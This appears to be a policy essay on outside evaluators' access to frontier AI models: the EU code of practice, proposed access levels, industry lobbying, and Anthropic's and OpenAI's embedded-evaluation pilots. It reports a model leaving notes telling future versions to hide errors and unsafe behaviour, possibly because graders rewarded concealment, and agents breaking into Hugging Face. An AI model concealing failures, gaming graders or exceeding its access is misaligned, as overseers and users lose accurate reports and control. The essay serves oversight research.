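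An evaluator who relied only on the wording about mitigations could end up testing through a model that rewrites prompts. The rules on elicitation mostly prevent this. They require testers to use prompt engineering where it helps, which an evaluator can't do properly if another model rewords every prompt. Each signatory must also include the system prompt in the report it sends to the AI Office before a release.

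The report to the AI Office must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited. This is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, except that the regulator sees the comparison and the public may not. The report must describe what access the external evaluators received, so the AI Office should at least know when a developer gave them only the ordinary product.

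### When developers can skip outside tests

A signatory doesn't need external evaluators if it looked for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and nothing else known about it suggests a materially higher risk. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as the earlier model without having gone through the code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no good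 reason to think it unsafe.

A provider layer could affect this exemption in an unfortunate way. Suppose the earlier model scored 50% on a virology benchmark. The new model could score 70%, but a classifier blocks 30% of the questions, and the developer counts those as failures. If the blocked questions are about as hard as the rest, the measured score is

0.7 × 70% = 49%,

and the new model seems no more capable than the old one. It could then escape the outside tests that would have revealed the mistake. The chapter guards against this to some extent, because the benchmarks have to meet its general rules for evaluations, which include the standard for elicitation. But the developer runs these benchmarks itself, and the AI Office sees only the justification in the report.

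### Three levels of appropriate access

The code repeatedly calls for what is "appropriate", which by its definition can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each of these three standards. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they receive, and how much time they have.

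| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, best practice | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safety measures and how well the filters work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2, state of the art | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, word probabilities and classifier responses | Adds sampling settings, tool configurations and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
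| 3, more innovative | Adds full access to internal values and to the classifiers themselves | Adds details of the training data, filter thresholds and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Helpful-only models and disabled classifiers are in level 1, which Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum under the code. The code explicitly gives evaluators access to the least restricted version after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should also have it before release, because the risks and costs are about the same. The argument is sound, and the code's appendix on testing teams supports it directly, but the appendix adds "as appropriate", so a developer can still argue that a particular test doesn't need a helpful-only model.

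Prompt revision isn't in any of the three access levels. The nearest item is the architecture of the scaffolding around a model, which Charnock and colleagues say includes "prompt construction", but developers would disclose that only at level 3. An evaluator at level 1 could therefore have a helpful-only model with every classifier off and not know that a language model was rewriting the prompts. This is probably an oversight, since Charnock and colleagues were thinking about dangerous capabilities in language models, where rewriting is rarer. It would be easy to fix, because a developer that can switch off a classifier at level 1 can generally switch off a rewriter too, with less risk.

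Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at level 1 of their scheme lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones, but the scheme allows them 20 business days, which the code considers enough for this. They also say that no frontier company seems to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. But xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given more than five weeks for Grok 4, which would be at least 25 business days, though it didn't say to whom.

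The levels also have no official standing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement about what is appropriate, and they based the levels on public information about what companies already provide. If "best practice" means what most developers do, developers could lower the standard by collectively doing less. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could clearly provide level 2 access today. They know of no case in which external evaluators have tried level 3 on a closed model.

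### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have drawn up their own minimum conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025). It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It also recommends that evaluators receive the system prompt, information about the training data, internal test results and any known vulnerabilities, where relevant. Under the standard, evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model if its users can.

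This standard judges access by whether it serves the purpose of the evaluation, much like the Commission's clause on constraints. Access through a prompt rewriter would not be sufficient for testing what the model can do, so the standard can cover prompt revision without mentioning it, and it will also cover any new layers developers add later. However, a developer and an evaluator can both accept the wording and still disagree about whether the access was sufficient. A list like the one in level 1 leaves less room for disagreement but goes out of date.

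The texts also differ in whom they compare the evaluator with. For fine-tuning, AEF-1 starts from what users can do. The code starts from what a person misusing the model could do, and the Commission's regulation starts from the access the developer's employees have. The difference matters for helpful-only models, which users never see and someone misusing the model might have to make, but which employees at several developers already have.

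### Microsoft's objection and the reply

While the code was still a draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* made the industry's case against it. The paper has no named author, but it is one of the papers Microsoft's German subsidiary filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. According to the register's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the company sent its comments to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

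Microsoft complained that the draft expected developers, on request, to give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models and enough time, engineering support and computing power. It said this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which developers gave selected assessors access subject to strict guidelines and to security and confidentiality restrictions. For testing after release, it wanted the code to recognise methods that don't need such access, including outside research, responsible disclosure of flaws, and bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws.

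The point about norms was fair in early 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators had mostly tested finished models through an API. It is weaker now because, by the end of that year, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had all reported giving at least one outside tester a helpful-only or base model. In any case, a code limited to what companies already did would have changed nothing for evaluators.

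Bug bounties don't replace this access either, because they usually test whether the product's safeguards hold, not what the model could do without them.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) replied to the industry's opposition in general, without naming Microsoft. They argued that a company that tests its own model is grading its own work, and that AI testers have so much freedom in choosing methods that their results can easily become biased. European law already requires outside checks on boilers and syringes, and the largest online platforms must undergo external scrutiny every year. Small companies that build on someone else's model lack the bargaining power to demand proof that it is safe, so an independent assessment would help them. The cost would be minimal for companies that spend millions or even billions on training.

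This is a good argument for having outsiders test models, but it barely addresses Microsoft's complaint about how much access they should get. An evaluator who loses a password could give someone a tool for breaking into computer networks, a risk that boiler inspections don't carry. The security measures that Charnock and colleagues recommend are the answer to that concern.

The final code gave both sides part of what they wanted. Soder and Oueslati had proposed outside testing by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The code adopts this almost exactly, but adds the exemption for similarly safe models. It says developers should provide "adequate" access and take account of the security risks. Microsoft had also objected to formal reviews of each company's safety framework every six months, and under the final code they are generally due every 12 months.

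The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed the final version of the code for better protecting trade secrets and fitting the Act more closely, as Agence Europe reported in *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, also found the text simpler and closer to the law, but called the testing duties very broad and vaguely worded. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

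Bitkom has a point about the code's vagueness, since neither developers nor evaluators can be sure whether a week of testing through an API would breach it. The AI Office would reduce this doubt by adopting something like Charnock and colleagues' levels.

Microsoft also argued in its paper that the code should cover only what developers can do "exclusively at the model layer", and that other rules should cover the products built on top. The final chapter partly accepts this. It covers models and not AI systems, but developers are still expected to consider the software around a model where it affects the risk. Microsoft's argument could help evaluators, because if the rules are about the model, a developer can hardly offer the finished product as a substitute. A rewriter, a router and an added system prompt belong to the layers that Microsoft wanted to leave out.

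## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

The European Commission can demand the same access that a developer's own employees have. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised similar access to outside evaluators, whom the companies would choose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access".

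In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company while it trains and uses its models. External evaluators have more often had a few days with a model just before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days for its tests of GPT-6 Astra, got four, and reduced the scope of its work. An evaluator who spends months inside the company could repeat a failed run or ask why two versions of a model score differently. They might also be able to read the software between the prompt and the model, and reading it would probably have exposed the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

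### What the companies' statements cover

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They will observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. One purpose is to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI is more concrete about what its evaluators may receive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list: model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the researchers responsible. Each evaluator gets only some of these, depending on the assessment.

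Both descriptions therefore include models in training, but neither mentions helpful-only models or disabled classifiers. Access that matched an employee's would include both wherever staff use them, as OpenAI's staff did when testing Astra. An evaluator would still be wise to specify them in the contract, because the parties could easily disagree about what "comparable" covers.

Checkpoints are a partial substitute. An embedded researcher who samples one probably sends the prompt straight to the model, without the app's router or system prompt, but the checkpoint may already have learned to refuse.

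### Faculty and the open letter

Anthropic appointed its first embedded evaluator on 18 September: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

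The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions. The evaluator should not

- belong to a frontier AI company or take direction from one
- have other significant commercial business with such a company
- accept any payment that depends on what it finds.

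Accenture fails the condition on commercial business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could cost it sales. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. There is no sign that Accenture fails the other two conditions.

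Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Pooled funding would stop a developer from threatening to withhold an evaluator's fee. It would not affect Accenture's separate income from selling Claude services.

The deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to appoint other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. AFP reports that Anthropic was also in talks with METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, and that METR would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

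METR is unpaid for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. It works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

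The letter's conditions would also shrink an already small field. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, says that people with the right expertise will usually have had contact with the companies. Personal ties are therefore hard to avoid, and evaluators can at best disclose them, but a consulting company can much more easily avoid a contract to sell the product it is testing.

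### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI named its first embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from announcements by two of the evaluators: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

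| Evaluator | What it will study | What it can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Six people for four months, on agreed questions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
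| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR seems to have the most freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities, search the records for problems that OpenAI's monitors missed, and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. METR and OpenAI had yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover the monitors themselves. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first pilot with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

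Goodfire's arrangement is the furthest from an independent evaluation. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which thezvi says looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to judge models it had helped to fix.

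The four pilots examine what models tend to do and how well OpenAI would notice it. None measures dangerous capabilities, so the lack of any mention of helpful-only versions matters less here. But the embedded teams don't replace the capability tests that SecureBio and UK AISI ran on Astra with its classifiers off, and such tests still depend on short, separately negotiated access.

### How close this is to an employee's access

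The contracts give evaluators less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo's staff can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

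Apollo's access to documents is also limited. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and the results of training runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo could suggest more employees to talk to, and it calls the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

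OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That is probably true, and Apollo's team will see far more than any customer could.

It still isn't what Altman promised. Part of the difficulty is that "employee-like" was never precise, since a large company presumably doesn't let every employee see everything. METR offered a better definition in October, proposing that evaluators ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". An OpenAI researcher studying misaligned models would surely have access to Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's proposal and points out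 that OpenAI itself called METR's pilot less expansive than METR had outlined. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.)

According to thezvi, none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This may be their most important omission, since Anthropic gave such checks as one of the purposes of embedding evaluators. An agreed list of questions is also a poor way to find a layer or a practice that no outsider has heard of.

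In August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters reports that the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

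The researchers also had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Wider access without more people and time would make this problem worse.

By December, the limits on Apollo's pilot were drawing criticism again. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Their prediction about the planned four-month study seems to rest on terms Apollo had already published, but it is plausible. To show that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need records of all that use, and it will see only selected models and periods.

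### Who decides what the public reads

In his pledge, Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

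Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said that returning evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. Reuters doesn't say whether Faculty counts as new. If it does, Anthropic could refuse to approve a report by Faculty, even though Faculty is the first evaluator Anthropic appointed under its pledge of no editorial control.

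OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication in its September principles for outside assessors. Delaying publication is sensible for a security flaw that a reader could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a safety test was badly designed.

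Some existing contracts already give the companies considerable power over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry and do little harm when a tester sees only a finished product. But an embedded evaluator works mostly with unpublished information, so the same clause gives the company something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

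For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but that METR approved the final text.

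OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. A contract that guarantees editorial independence can't remove that pressure, because the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator back.

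Apollo's terms place an unusual limit on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for three days during a training run. Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, for instance from logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not that it concerned a monitor.

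The right to describe these limits, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", is still valuable. An evaluator who wasn't allowed to see a certain model can say so, and readers won't mistake silence about that model for a clean result.

### When the evidence is a trade secret

Reuters reports that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments over redactions. The overlap is hard to avoid because a model's bad behaviour often results from how the company trained it.

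UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who wanted to know why would have to look at the training tasks and at what the automatic graders rewarded. If the graders had given full marks to work that concealed a failed test, that would largely explain the behaviour and suggest that other models trained on the same tasks might behave the same way. But the tasks and graders are expensive to build, and a competitor who read a full description could copy the good ones.

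Provider layers raise the same difficulty. An embedded evaluator could perhaps read the reasoning that OpenAI's system retained while GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and confirm that the system had added nothing. But to prove this to readers, the evaluator might have to explain how OpenAI condenses long conversations, which is the kind of engineering that gave Astra its higher score.

An evaluator can sometimes publish its conclusion but withhold the details. For example, it could report that training rewarded concealment but not describe the graders. Apollo's agreement allows something like this. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that other researchers may then be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. A government body could check them if it had the right to read the unredacted report,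 an arrangement Bowen and colleagues proposed for hazardous test results.

Developers also worry about what evaluators will remember after they leave. Reuters says the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's published protocols have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period seems reasonable given this much access, although it is harder on a small nonprofit than on Accenture, which can assign a separate team to each client. Constant observation would do more damage, since employees are unlikely to speak frankly about a problem while a colleague is listening for the company.

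### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, while still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that the violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* relayed the Journal's allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with a safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. Neither the organisation nor the information was publicly identified.

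The researchers' account focuses on the evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given that Altman had already promised it publicly. He says nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

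All three also published an open letter asking OpenAI's board and safety committees to preserve the company's ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly about risks.

OpenAI rejected that interpretation on 9 October. Its research leaders said, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced five weeks later.

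The two accounts could both be true, since the researchers may have broken a real rule while trying to help evaluators OpenAI had invited in. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, employees who are unsure what evaluators may see now have a strong reason to say less. OpenAI's list of approved staff and its rule on attestation at least make it clearer what is allowed, but they do so by routing conversations between employees and evaluators through the company.

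### What could make access compulsory in the United States

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the one-page document's four safety measures is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses safety practices. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could satisfy this measure by having an auditor read its procedures and interview its managers, without letting the auditor send a prompt to a model.

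The accord's commitments are therefore much weaker than what the companies had promised two weeks earlier. OpenAI cited these commitments when it announced its pilots. thezvi notes that it didn't mention Altman's pledge, and takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker accord.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported around the time of the signing that no such law existed.

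In Illinois's SB 315, California's 2026 auditing laws and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, the wording on access matters more than the word "audit". An auditor who is allowed to examine only procedures can confirm that a developer ran its tests and followed its own safety plan, but not that the scores are right. To catch a score that a classifier had lowered, the auditor needs a legal right to run the model without the classifier for long enough to repeat the test. The European regulation comes close to giving the Commission's own experts this right.

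American authorities can already investigate a developer after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into the AI companies. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Such cases can force a company to hand over documents, and perhaps to let an expert inspect a model, but they would be a slow way to learn what an unreleased model can do.
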